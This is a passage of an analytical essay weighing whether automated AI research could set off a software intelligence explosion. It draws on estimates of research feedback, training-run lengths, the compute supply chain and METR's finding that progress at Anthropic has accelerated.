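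The paper then estimates the actual gain. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about 4 times as productive. Spread over the 16 points, this gain is $\ln 4/16$, or about 9% per point. The feedback is therefore "not currently strong enough", though the paper adds that it appears to be strengthening.

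Several of these inputs probably make the loop look stronger than it is. Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues from the growth in Anthropic's code output that the true figure is plausibly above 2. A twofold gain would mean about 4% a point. The survey also measures people's productivity, not total research effort. If labour accounts for a third of research, 9% becomes 3%. The figure of 6.5 is also probably too high, because it comes from comparing many models, and those with more compute tend to have better software too.

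Other choices in the paper make the loop look weaker. With Ho's tenfold rate of software progress instead of threefold, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below the paper's estimate of 9%. The 9% is also an average over a period in which the benefit of AI was rising. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4. The gain would then average 9% a point but reach 17% a point at the end, which is above the threshold.

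The conclusion that the loop is too weak is therefore plausible but uncertain. It would be more convincing if the 9% included the correction for labour's share, which the paper mentions but does not apply.

### Naam's estimate

The futurist Ramez Naam, in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, argues that the AI self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very fast and autonomous self-improvement to arrive at some point. But because diminishing returns affect every step, he doubts that it will run away without a major conceptual breakthrough. He adds that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

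Naam's estimate that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is the threshold. This is less of an outlier than it seems, because the inputs to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* can give a similar result. The paper's own figures imply a strength of 0.56, but this drops to 0.19 if labour is a third of research, and to 0.09 if AI has also only doubled productivity.

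It is harder to explain why Forethought's figure is so much higher. The two papers define the return to research differently. Forethought's $r$ already includes the share of research that depends on labour, and it counts software in copies of an AI researcher. Davidson and Houlden treat each doubling of training efficiency as worth four times as many copies. Converting their median values to the other paper's units gives this comparison:

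| | Forethought, after full automation | *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, today | The same, with labour a third of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Research effort after efficiency doubles | 2× | 1.5× | 1.1× |
| Strength of the loop | 1.2 | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The papers nearly agree on how quickly ideas get harder to find. They differ mainly on how much research effort a better AI system adds, partly because they describe different situations. Today, an improved model helps people with some of their tasks. If AI did all the work, an improved model would raise the output of the entire research force.

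Full automation could therefore strengthen the loop several times over even if diminishing returns stayed the same. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that imply each ECI point is worth 15–30% more copies of the AI system. If AI did all the research labour and labour counted for half of research effort, the strength of the loop would be between about 0.5 and 1. This range excludes gains from software that lets each copy run on less compute, and including them could push the upper end past the threshold. But the estimates are old and combine two studies that used different tasks and models.

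These calculations also assume that extra copies add useful labour, as extra people do. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam doubts this and argues that large numbers of agents get through many problems faster but help much less with harder ones, where the gains may level off completely.

METR found something similar when it had agents speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, then made almost no progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so we can't infer from them how a large automated laboratory would perform. But they suggest that estimates of $r$ based on human researchers may be too high for present AI systems.

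### Replies and the possibility of a short burst

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, from November 2026, summarises the debate after Naam's posts. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are on Naam's side. They fitted an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. METR's evidence that Claude is already speeding up research at Anthropic is on the other side, as is an argument by Dwarkesh Patel. None of the replies it describes recalculates the strength of the loop.

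Patel compares AI research with mathematics, where AI took about three years to go from unreliable arithmetic to solving a famous open problem. He thinks AI research is similar, because persistence and a lot of computing power can uncover many easy improvements that people have missed. If he's right, the average gain of 9% a point is weak evidence of what will happen once AI systems can find those improvements on their own.

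But easy improvements could run out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the term "growth spurt" for when a loop is strong enough for acceleration at one moment but too weak soon afterwards. Its example is a low-level program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, so its efficiency can at most double. Similarly, if two parts of training each use half of the compute and AI can improve only one of them, even eliminating that part's compute use would only double overall efficiency. Progress would speed up while AI was improving that part, then slow down unless AI also learned to improve the other.

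## The time taken by full training runs

In the calculations of $r$, a better method helps the automated researchers as soon as they find it. That is true of some methods, but a new architecture can't help them until a developer has trained a model with it, and a frontier training run takes about three months however fast the research goes. In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson name this delay as one of the two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion.

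Suppose a company releases a new model every 12 months, after nine months of research and three of training. If automated researchers did the research instantly, the company could still release only four models a year. Each model might be a bigger improvement than before, so the pace of progress could rise more than fourfold. But a new method would still take three months to make the automated researchers better at research.

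### If runs get shorter gradually

Tom Davidson examines the objection in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls a rough research note. He treats each generation as two steps, improving the software and then training a model with it. To double the pace of progress, a company has to do both in half the time. With his median parameters, improving the software takes half as long after software efficiency has doubled about five times.

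Training is easier to speed up. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company normally trains a better model with the same compute. It can instead train an equally good model with half the compute, which takes half the time on the same chips. Halving the training time this way takes one doubling of efficiency, so the pace of progress doubles after six doublings instead of five. Davidson concludes that acceleration takes about 20% longer.

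In every scenario, retraining adds one to the number of software doublings needed before the pace of progress doubles. The number rises from two to three, for example, or from one to two. Retraining therefore matters most where progress would have accelerated fastest. On this account, it never turns acceleration into a slowdown, because the extra doubling only delays the next increase in pace.

### If automation comes suddenly

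Davidson's second model gives a much longer delay. It assumes that a company has just finished a 100-day run of $10^{29}$ FLOP, and that the resulting AI can do all of the company's AI research. The company then uses half of that compute to find better methods and half to train the same AI further. The AI's productivity rises in proportion to the total effective compute that has gone into it.

At first the original run weighs the AI down. After 60 days the methods are about four times as efficient, but the total effective compute is only 1.6 times what it was, because most of it still comes from the first 100 days. The total is 2.5 times the original after 100 days and 13 times after 200. (Forethought also describes the last figure as a hundredfold increase, which doesn't match its own table.)

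For comparison, Davidson ran a version in which every new method helps immediately. Research starts at the same speed in both versions: with the labour available on the first day, software efficiency would double in 35 days. He then recorded how long software takes to "go to infinity":

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
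|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | none given | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

A 100-day first run makes the explosion take about three times as long, and a 30-day one about twice as long. The last row is also extreme because software there starts out doubling every two weeks. In the other rows, the explosion takes at least 10 months for a company whose first run takes 100 days.

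The infinity is an artefact of equations in which each doubling is quicker than the last, and Davidson expects AI to run into some other limit first. It's worth checking whether the comparison survives without the infinity. Let $Q$ be cumulative research and $L$ the productivity of the automated researchers, both starting at 1. With time in days, the second row of the table comes to roughly

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = \frac{L}{60} \qquad \frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{Q^{1.5}}{200}$$

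and without retraining the second equation becomes $L = Q^{1.5}$. Solving both versions gives these times:

| Productivity of the automated researchers | No retraining | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the start | 2 months | 6 months |
| 1,000 times the start | 3.5 months | 11 months |
| Infinite | 4 months | 15 months |

The approximate times in the last row are slightly shorter than the 5 and 16 months in Davidson's spreadsheets. But retraining makes the process take three to four times as long at every stopping point. The infinity makes the dates unreliable but hardly affects this ratio.

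The gradual model adds 20% and the sudden model 200%, mainly because they differ in the length of the first run. In the sudden case, a run still takes 100 days when software is already improving about ten times as fast as today. In the gradual case, the company has shortened its runs from 100 days to 10 by the time progress is that fast. A small part of the difference arises because the headline example of 5 and 16 months assumes three doublings, for which the gradual model would add a third rather than 20%. Which model is closer to the truth therefore depends on how suddenly automation arrives and on whether companies have shortened their runs by then.

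### How long runs take now

Training runs have been getting longer so far. Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year across 38 frontier language models released since 2020. At that rate, a three-month run becomes a six-month run in about two years. The first transformer trained for 12 hours on 8 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trained for about two months on around 16,000. Runs of more than six months are rare because the methods and chips go out of date in the meantime.

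This trend looks bad for the gradual model, but companies had a good reason to lengthen their runs, and the reason would disappear if software progress sped up. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, imagine a developer who wants the best possible model by a deadline $T$ and has to choose a starting time $S$. Starting early gives the run more time, while starting late gives it better chips and methods. If these improve at a combined rate $g$, the effective compute of the run is proportional to

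$$e^{gS}(T - S)$$

which is largest when the run lasts exactly $1/g$. With chips improving about 1.35-fold a year and algorithms 3-fold, $g$ is $0.30 + 1.10$, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A developer who trains for longer than that will lose to one who started later. Epoch AI expects run lengths to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

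Growing budgets also give developers a reason to wait. When Sevilla and colleagues include them, using older growth rates, the best length for a training run is 6.5 months. If the developer can add new chips during a run, it has less reason to wait, and the best length rises to 10.2 months. Companies that rent a small part of a large cloud, however, do best to wait, then train briefly on a very large number of chips.

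In Davidson's sudden case, algorithms double in efficiency about every month, so $g$ is about 8.3 on fixed hardware and the same formula gives a best run of around six weeks. Runs of 100 days would then be too long. However, the run that produced the first automated researchers would have taken place when progress was slower and a longer run made sense. The 100-day column is therefore realistic for the first generation after a sudden breakthrough but too pessimistic for later ones.

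Release dates are a poor guide to how often companies train from scratch. In March 2025 Forethought put the gap between frontier models at one to two years. OpenAI released GPT-5 about six months after GPT-4.5, but much of the improvement came from post-training. Short gaps between releases therefore don't prove that full training runs have become more frequent.

### How far more chips can shorten a run

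Davidson's reply to the objection relies on spreading a smaller amount of training over the same number of chips, and he warns that retraining could slow progress much more if this isn't possible. In each training step, the program runs a batch of tokens through the network and then adjusts the parameters once. Thousands of chips can share a batch, but each step can start only after the previous one finishes.

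Bigger batches mean fewer steps, up to a point. A larger batch gives a more precise estimate of how to adjust the parameters, and past a size known as the critical batch size, more precision hardly helps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, quote a formula for the improvement from one step with batch size $b$:

$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + b_{\text{crit}}/b}$$

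At the critical batch size, a training step achieves half of the greatest possible improvement, so a larger batch can at most double the progress per step. With a batch four times as large, a step achieves 80% of the greatest possible improvement, which is only 1.6 times the progress for four times the compute.

Larger batches sped up the training of Google's BERT only up to a point. According to *Power Lines* (2025), developers cut its training from three days to 76 minutes by raising the batch from 65,000 tokens to 4 million. When they later doubled the batch from about 8 million tokens to 17 million, training got no faster. *Power Lines* predicts a critical batch size of 12 million tokens for BERT.

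The critical batch size grows during training, and *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) recommends starting with a small batch and doubling it as the critical size increases. The critical size also grows with the amount of data and depends much less on the size of the model, as *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) confirms. Training on less data therefore shortens a run less than proportionally. In one fit that Epoch AI cites, the critical batch size grows as $D^{0.47}$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens. A run on a quarter of the tokens can then use only about half the batch size, so it still needs about half as many steps.

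Within each step, the chips have to exchange results, which takes time even when there is little to send. Data passes through the network's layers in order, and after each layer's calculations the chips wait for one another. Suppose a model has $N$ parameters, trains on $20N$ tokens as Chinchilla did, and uses batches of $B$ tokens. It needs $20N/B$ steps. With two matrix multiplications per layer, in both directions through the network, each step includes $4n$ delays, where $n$ is the number of layers. If each delay lasts $\tau$, a run of length $t$ can train at most

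$$N = \frac{tB}{80\,n\,\tau}$$

parameters. For a three-month run with batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, this gives about 400 trillion parameters, or $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP. No number of extra chips can get past this limit, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall.

Chips start to sit idle long before that. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that with Nvidia's H100 chips and ordinary connections, a three-month run becomes noticeably inefficient above about $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, because the chips spend too much time moving data. Past this point, doubling the number of chips makes a run only about 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast. The estimate depends heavily on how quickly the critical batch grows with the size of the run. One published fit raises the threshold to about $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, and another, which they consider rather optimistic, raises it to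 $3 \times 10^{33}$. Faster connections between chips also help.

Davidson's run of $10^{29}$ FLOP is five times the cautious estimate. It would leave some of its chips' capacity unused but is still far from the latency wall. Training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so the wall is proportional to the square of the training time. The run could therefore in principle finish in about six days.

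Once a run reaches the limit on parallel training, halving its length means cutting its compute to a quarter. The company would then need two software doublings instead of one to make up for the lost compute, and the pace of progress would double after seven doublings instead of six. By this calculation, the limit slows the acceleration but doesn't stop it. However, the calculation assumes that new methods work just as well in small runs. If some of them save more compute at larger scale, a company that keeps shrinking its runs loses part of the benefit, and each halving takes more software progress.

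Reinforcement learning may be harder to shorten than pre-training. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the training program can't score an attempt before it ends. More chips allow more attempts at once but do little to speed up any single one. As a hypothetical example, if an attempt takes an hour and every adjustment to the model has to wait for a full set of attempts, 1,000 adjustments take six weeks. If the attempts are research tasks that last a day, 100 adjustments take more than three months. Developers can let the model begin new attempts before the slowest ones finish, but it then learns partly from attempts made by an older version of itself. The delay grows as the tasks get longer, and teaching AI to do research probably requires long tasks.

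### Research during training

In Davidson's gradual model, research and training alternate. He points out that in reality they overlap, since a company can keep looking for better methods while its next model trains. Most of its chips are free for this because final training runs use only a small part of research and development compute.

Research can continue during a full training run, but the new model still arrives with a delay. During a 100-day run, the AI models doing the research are still the previous generation, and the model in training uses methods that were new when the run began. A company could get a new model every month by starting a monthly run on a third of its training chips, but each model would be trained with a third of the compute, and its methods would be three months old when the run ended.

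The sudden model's even split of compute between training and experiments also differs from what companies do today. If a company gave only a tenth of its compute to training, its researchers could run more experiments but would wait longer for their discoveries to make them more productive. Davidson doesn't try to find the best split, which depends on how much each new method helps.

### Improving a model without starting again

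In Davidson's sudden model, "retraining" means that the company keeps adding to the same AI instead of training a new one from scratch. He mentions that Ege Erdil has made a version in which each generation does start from scratch, but gives no results from it. Under that assumption, progress would come in jumps, and software could never become infinitely efficient in a few months, because only a limited number of training runs fit into that time.

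The length of training runs matters for the most dramatic forecasts, such as five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year. If every gain required a new full training run, a company doing 100-day runs back to back would train fewer than four generations of models in that year, and each would have to be about 23 times as efficient as the last. With 30-day runs, each generation would have to be only about 2.6 times as efficient as the last.

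But companies don't have to start again for every improvement. A reader of *The longest training run* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that developers regularly save their progress during a run and can resume from it, even with an improved learning method. This works for changes to the training program or the data, and better data may account for much of recent software progress. It's much harder when the network's layout changes, because the old parameters may not fit the new design. Continuing a run couldn't have turned a half-trained LSTM into a transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the progress in pre-training to the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

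Post-training can also greatly improve a finished model. The roughly tenfold gain that Ho and Berg estimated for reasoning models equals more than three software doublings. Reinforcement learning adds some delay, but the company doesn't repeat the pre-training.

Some gains need no training. Forethought lists better prompts, better tool use and ways of running the same model on less compute. If a company halves the compute each of its automated researchers needs, it can run twice as many of them the same day. Davidson left these gains and post-training out of his retraining models, and he thinks large gains from these sources could allow a very fast takeoff without a new training run from scratch.

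For progress to keep accelerating between runs, these quick gains would have to be large enough to keep the return to research above 1. If a share $f$ of software progress, measured in logarithms, can reach the automated researchers without a new run, that return is $f \times r$ instead of $r$. With Forethought's median $r$ of 1.2, $f$ would have to be above 83%. If $f$ were only 50%, the return would be 0.6, and progress would slow down until the next model was ready.

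## How far automation can speed the supply of compute

While it waits for a training run to finish, a company can also buy more chips or get more out of the ones it has. Arguments about a software intelligence explosion hold hardware roughly fixed, but the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing, and automated researchers could try to make it grow faster. The useful computing power that a year's purchases add is roughly

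$$\text{spending} \times \text{peak performance per dollar} \times \text{utilisation}$$

where utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that real programs reach. Chip output, data-centre construction and electricity aren't further factors in this product. They limit how many chips a company's money can buy and switch on.

### How fast each part grows

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents data on 500 large AI computing clusters that began operating between 2019 and 2025. The performance of the leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year, about equally because of more chips and better chips. Their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year and their power demand 2.0-fold. In March 2025 the largest, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, which cost about $7 billion, and needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 American households.

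Using sales data, which cover more of the industry, Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced older ones.

From the last quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2024, spending on the chips in Epoch AI's data rose about 2.5-fold and performance per dollar about 1.4-fold. Over the next year, spending rose only 1.6-fold while performance per dollar rose 1.8-fold, so better chips contributed more than higher spending to that year's growth in compute.

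The largest data centres are growing faster than the chip supply. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Chip sales, measured in computing power, have grown 2.5-fold a year, so the biggest data centres, as well as the leading laboratories, have received a growing share of the chips.

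Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to become the main constraint. If their trends continue, the leading cluster in 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. They think the chips and the money are within reach, but 9 gigawatts is about the output of nine nuclear reactors, and no industrial site has used that much. Power efficiency has improved only 1.34-fold a year, nearly all of it from newer chips. At that rate, if a cluster's power supply stopped growing, its performance would take about 2.4 years to double instead of nine months.

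| Part of the supply | Recent pace | What automated research could change within months | What it could change within years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | No clear trend; Pilz and colleagues assume 40% | Faster code, fewer idle chips | Little more, since 100% is the limit |
| Performance per dollar | 1.5× a year | Hardly anything | Chip designs, manufacturing methods |
| Spending | 1.6× in 2025 | Some, if better models attract money | A lot, if revenue keeps up |
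| Chip output | 2.5× a year, in computing power | Hardly anything | More factories, less waste |
| Data centres | Largest site doubles every 7 months | Planning and design | Construction, especially with robots |
| Electricity | Leading clusters' demand doubles every year | Training spread over several sites | Power stations and grid connections |

### Training code, the quickest route

A company can run faster code on its existing chips as soon as the code passes its tests, without waiting for a new factory or power station. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that searches for such code. Gemini models propose programs, automatic tests run and score them, and an evolutionary procedure chooses which ones the models should develop further.

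One of these programs improved the way Google assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. It recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average and had been in use for over a year by May 2025. A company whose computing power grows 2.5-fold a year adds 0.7% in about three days.

AlphaEvolve also found a faster kernel, a small program that performs one basic operation on the chip. This one handles a large matrix multiplication in Gemini. It ran 23% faster, but Gemini's training time fell by only 1%. Amdahl's law, a standard rule in computing, explains the difference. If one part of a job takes a share $f$ of the time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

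$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Google DeepMind's two figures imply that the kernel took about 5% of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have sped up training by only 5 or 6%.

Anthropic reports much bigger numbers from a test it runs on every model it releases. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3-fold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

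Anthropic warns against reading this as a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. At the 40% utilisation that Pilz and colleagues assume for large training runs, perfect code would be 2.5 times as fast, a one-time gain equal to one year's growth in the leading clusters. Claude could get a 52-fold gain from utilisation alone only if the starting code reached less than 2% of the chip's theoretical speed. Claude may also have found ways to train with fewer or less precise operations, but frontier developers probably use many of those methods already.

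The test also leaves out work that a cluster has to do, such as exchanging data between thousands of chips and recovering from crashed jobs, so Amdahl's law limits the gain here too. The test is more useful for comparing models, because all of them start with the same task. The rise from 3-fold to 52-fold is good evidence that Claude has become much better at this kind of engineering.

Agents find less to improve when experts have already tuned the code. In *KernelShift* (2026), which tests agents on Arm processors, the best results were up to 2.74 times as fast as code from general-purpose libraries, but the best agent reached only 0.70 times the speed of specialised kernels tuned by the vendor. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) finds that strong coding agents improve GPU kernels quickly at first, then get stuck well below the performance of expert code. Its own system, which reorganises a team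 of agents whenever progress stalls, eventually produced a kernel 1.21 times as fast as one production kernel.

Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speed-ups of 1.2-fold to 17-fold, but these are relative to baseline versions in PyTorch, a general-purpose machine-learning library. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Frontier AI companies have more reason than almost anyone to tune their training code, so I expect their gains to be closer to Gemini's 1% gain than to Klarna's doubling.

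Automation may help more by saving time. AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. New types of chip often need new kernels, so automated engineers could get good performance out of each generation sooner.

### Better chips and more chips

Forethought distinguishes two slower feedback loops. In the chip technology loop, AI systems design better chips, which then run more or better AI systems. In the chip production loop, AI systems help make more chips, and eventually robots could build and run the factories. The first loop can work with today's factories, while the second needs more physical equipment.

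The first loop has begun on a small scale. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU, its own type of AI chip. By May 2026 Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly to design TPUs. Google DeepMind hasn't said how much faster or cheaper the chips became, so the strength of this loop is unknown. A more efficient circuit is only one part of a chip, so Amdahl's law limits the overall gain here too.

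Better designs also don't speed up chips already in use. Suppose the stock of AI computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year, and from tomorrow every new chip is twice as powerful as it would have been. The stock would be only about 20% larger after three months than without the improvement, and 60% larger after a year.

This example leaves out the wait before the first chips arrive. Once a new generation ships, buyers can switch quickly. In Epoch AI's data, Blackwell chips rose from 20% of spending at the end of 2024 to 60% two quarters later. But engineers first have to design and test the chip, and manufacturers have to learn to make it in volume. Suppose design takes a year and manufacturing takes another. Designing the chip ten times as fast would shorten the two years to about 13 months, and no further speedup in design could bring the total below 12.

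Counting operations may understate how much new chips help automated researchers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. The higher figure accounts for memory and communication between chips, which also affect how fast agents run. The number of automated researchers the world's hardware can support may therefore grow faster than the compute available to train them.

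Making more chips is harder to speed up because each AI chip needs three scarce inputs at the same time: logic made in an advanced factory, high-bandwidth memory that feeds it data quickly, and advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes all three as in tight supply since 2023. Epoch AI found from component data that packaging was the first major bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025.

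Shortages of memory and packaging limit the supply of AI chips more than the shortage of logic does. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Producing logic faster would therefore hardly help without more memory and packaging. If suppliers made more of those, chip designers could get more logic by outbidding the makers of other products.

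Output can still rise quickly for one buyer. Broadcom, which partners with Google on its TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the computing power of those shipments doubled to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. That is ten times the number of chips Colossus had in March 2025. Broadcom and its suppliers had presumably arranged much of that capacity well in advance, so the jump is weak evidence of how fast they could respond to an unexpected order.

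### Revenue that buys chips

In the financial loop, better models attract customers and investors, whose money buys more chips to train and run the next models. AI systems don't have to design or build anything for this to happen. Pilz and colleagues think this loop is the main reason AI clusters have grown so much faster than traditional supercomputers, which mostly depended on government budgets.

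This loop can work within months for a single company, because it can use the money to rent chips that already exist. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* observed in May 2026 that frontier laboratories didn't yet use most of the world's AI compute, which left plenty for them to bid for. A company can also move chips between its own projects. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest industrial clusters consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. Renting chips and moving them between projects could both speed up work at the leading company, but they don't add to the world's supply.

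Extra spending increases the total supply of compute only if it produces more chips, and the same shortages limit how many can be made. If demand doubles but memory makers can raise output by only 20% this year, much of the extra spending goes into higher prices. Suppliers can use the profits to build factories, but the chips from those factories come later. Memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by May 2026, although some of that growth may reflect larger memories rather than higher prices.

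Money is also becoming a tighter limit. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would need outside finance or savings to keep increasing investment faster than income. Demand for AI output seems strong enough to attract finance, since Epoch AI found that demand was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. But investors would have to believe that customers will keep paying.

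Some of the money spent on compute currently goes to chip designers as profit, so avoiding that profit would buy more compute for the same money. Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at Google's own cost, while Nvidia's much newer GB300 delivers 2.3 times at the price customers pay. Epoch AI warns that this comparison favors Google's chips, because their cost excludes the margin an outside buyer would pay. If automated engineers made it easier for AI companies to design their own chips, more companies could avoid that margin, though they would still compete for the same packaging and memory.

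### Whether the physical delays will shrink

Much of the work in a data-centre project happens outside computers. Pilz and colleagues expect permits, equipment shortages and local opposition to make it difficult to build a 9-gigawatt site by 2030. AI systems can write a permit application in minutes, but they can't make officials decide faster or get electrical transformers delivered before they are built. Anthropic considers a stall in AI progress unlikely, but lists chip fabrication, grid expansion and interconnect bandwidth among the possible causes.

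However, recent projects have moved faster than people usually expect of heavy industry. Colossus went from 100,000 chips to 200,000 in five and a half months. Developers can also avoid some delays by spreading a training run across several sites when one site can't supply enough electricity, as Google and OpenAI reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5. Better software for this could arrive within months, although the sites together would still have to supply all the electricity the run needs.

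AI may also shorten the research behind manufacturing. Substrate, a chip-manufacturing company, used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography simulations several times faster. Lithography prints circuits onto silicon, and faster simulations could let engineers try fewer designs on real equipment. But the equipment still has to be built, and a chip factory needs many other processes to improve at the same time.

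Automation is most likely to shorten delays where people have been slow to plan, coordinate or approve spending. It is less likely to do so where machines, materials or electricity are scarce, unless robots can expand their production too. People completed the fast projects with existing factories and a lot of money, so those projects aren't evidence that automated research can build new factories at the same speed.

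Speeding up the supply of chips matters less if software improves quickly. In a software explosion lasting six months, the supply would grow only about 1.6-fold at its recent annual rate, and even doubling the logarithmic growth rate would raise that to only 2.5-fold. Over three years, the same doubling would raise growth from 16-fold to about 240-fold.

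## Whether AI assistance has already sped up progress

Most arguments about a software intelligence explosion rest on models of what automated researchers might do. There is also some direct evidence, from one company, of what AI assistance has already done. On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the extra speed probably came from using AI in research.

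METR had unusually good access to information from Anthropic. According to the parts of METR's report that thezvi quotes, Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas of the work, past improvements in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment for its evaluations, according to the American news outlet KSL, though AI companies give it access to their models.

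### A steeper line on Anthropic's index

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI, which probably draws on a larger set of internal benchmarks. Since October 2025, its models' scores on the AECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR wrote that Anthropic made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year".

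METR is less certain overall than that interval suggests, and wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3-fold or 3-fold. A 1.3-fold acceleration would mean Anthropic made about 16 months of progress in a year, a noticeable improvement but not a transformative one, while a 3-fold acceleration would mean it made three years of progress.

The change is recent. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic still fitted a single straight line, rising 13.6 points a year, to its eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7, which was released later but is weaker, was 1.0 point above it. Anthropic calculates the change in slope using only models that set a new record, so Opus 4.7 had no direct effect on it.

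When METR's scores for three unreleased models are included, a single jump in progress at Mythos, with the old rate otherwise unchanged, no longer fits the data well. thezvi notes that one could argue for that pattern from the released models alone. A jump puts a company ahead by a fixed number of months, while a faster rate of progress puts it further ahead every year. The unreleased models are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training runs finished between July and October 2026.

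Anthropic's estimates had been rising too. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold, and the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7-fold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku one because it includes newer, unreleased models. All these estimates use Anthropic's data, so they don't independently confirm one another. But if each new model did land above the old trend, one would expect the estimates to rise.

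METR lists reasons why it could be wrong about the speed-up in either direction (translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). The speed-up could be smaller than it looks because the AECI focuses on tasks with easily checked answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be larger because some growth rates have risen again recently, and because the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

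A slow start could make the speedup look larger than it was. If Anthropic should have been improving at 18 points a year before October 2025 but managed only 14 because of a problem it later fixed, a rise to 26.6 points a year would be 1.9 times the old rate but only about 1.5 times the rate it should have had. METR considered this possibility and still settled on a doubling, but the index alone can't rule it out.

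### Steady growth in training compute

METR says it is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It had Anthropic's training figures, which outsiders have to estimate. This is probably its firmest finding about causes, although the figures aren't public.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate and adds as much to progress as before, it can't explain why progress got faster. Suppose capability used to rise by 14 points a year, 7 from compute and 7 from software. If it now rises by 26.6 points a year and compute still adds 7, software must be adding 19.6. Software would then be improving 2.8 times as fast as before, even though overall progress is only 1.9 times as fast.

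In general, if compute used to account for a share $s$ of progress and overall progress is now $a$ times as fast, the speed-up in software is

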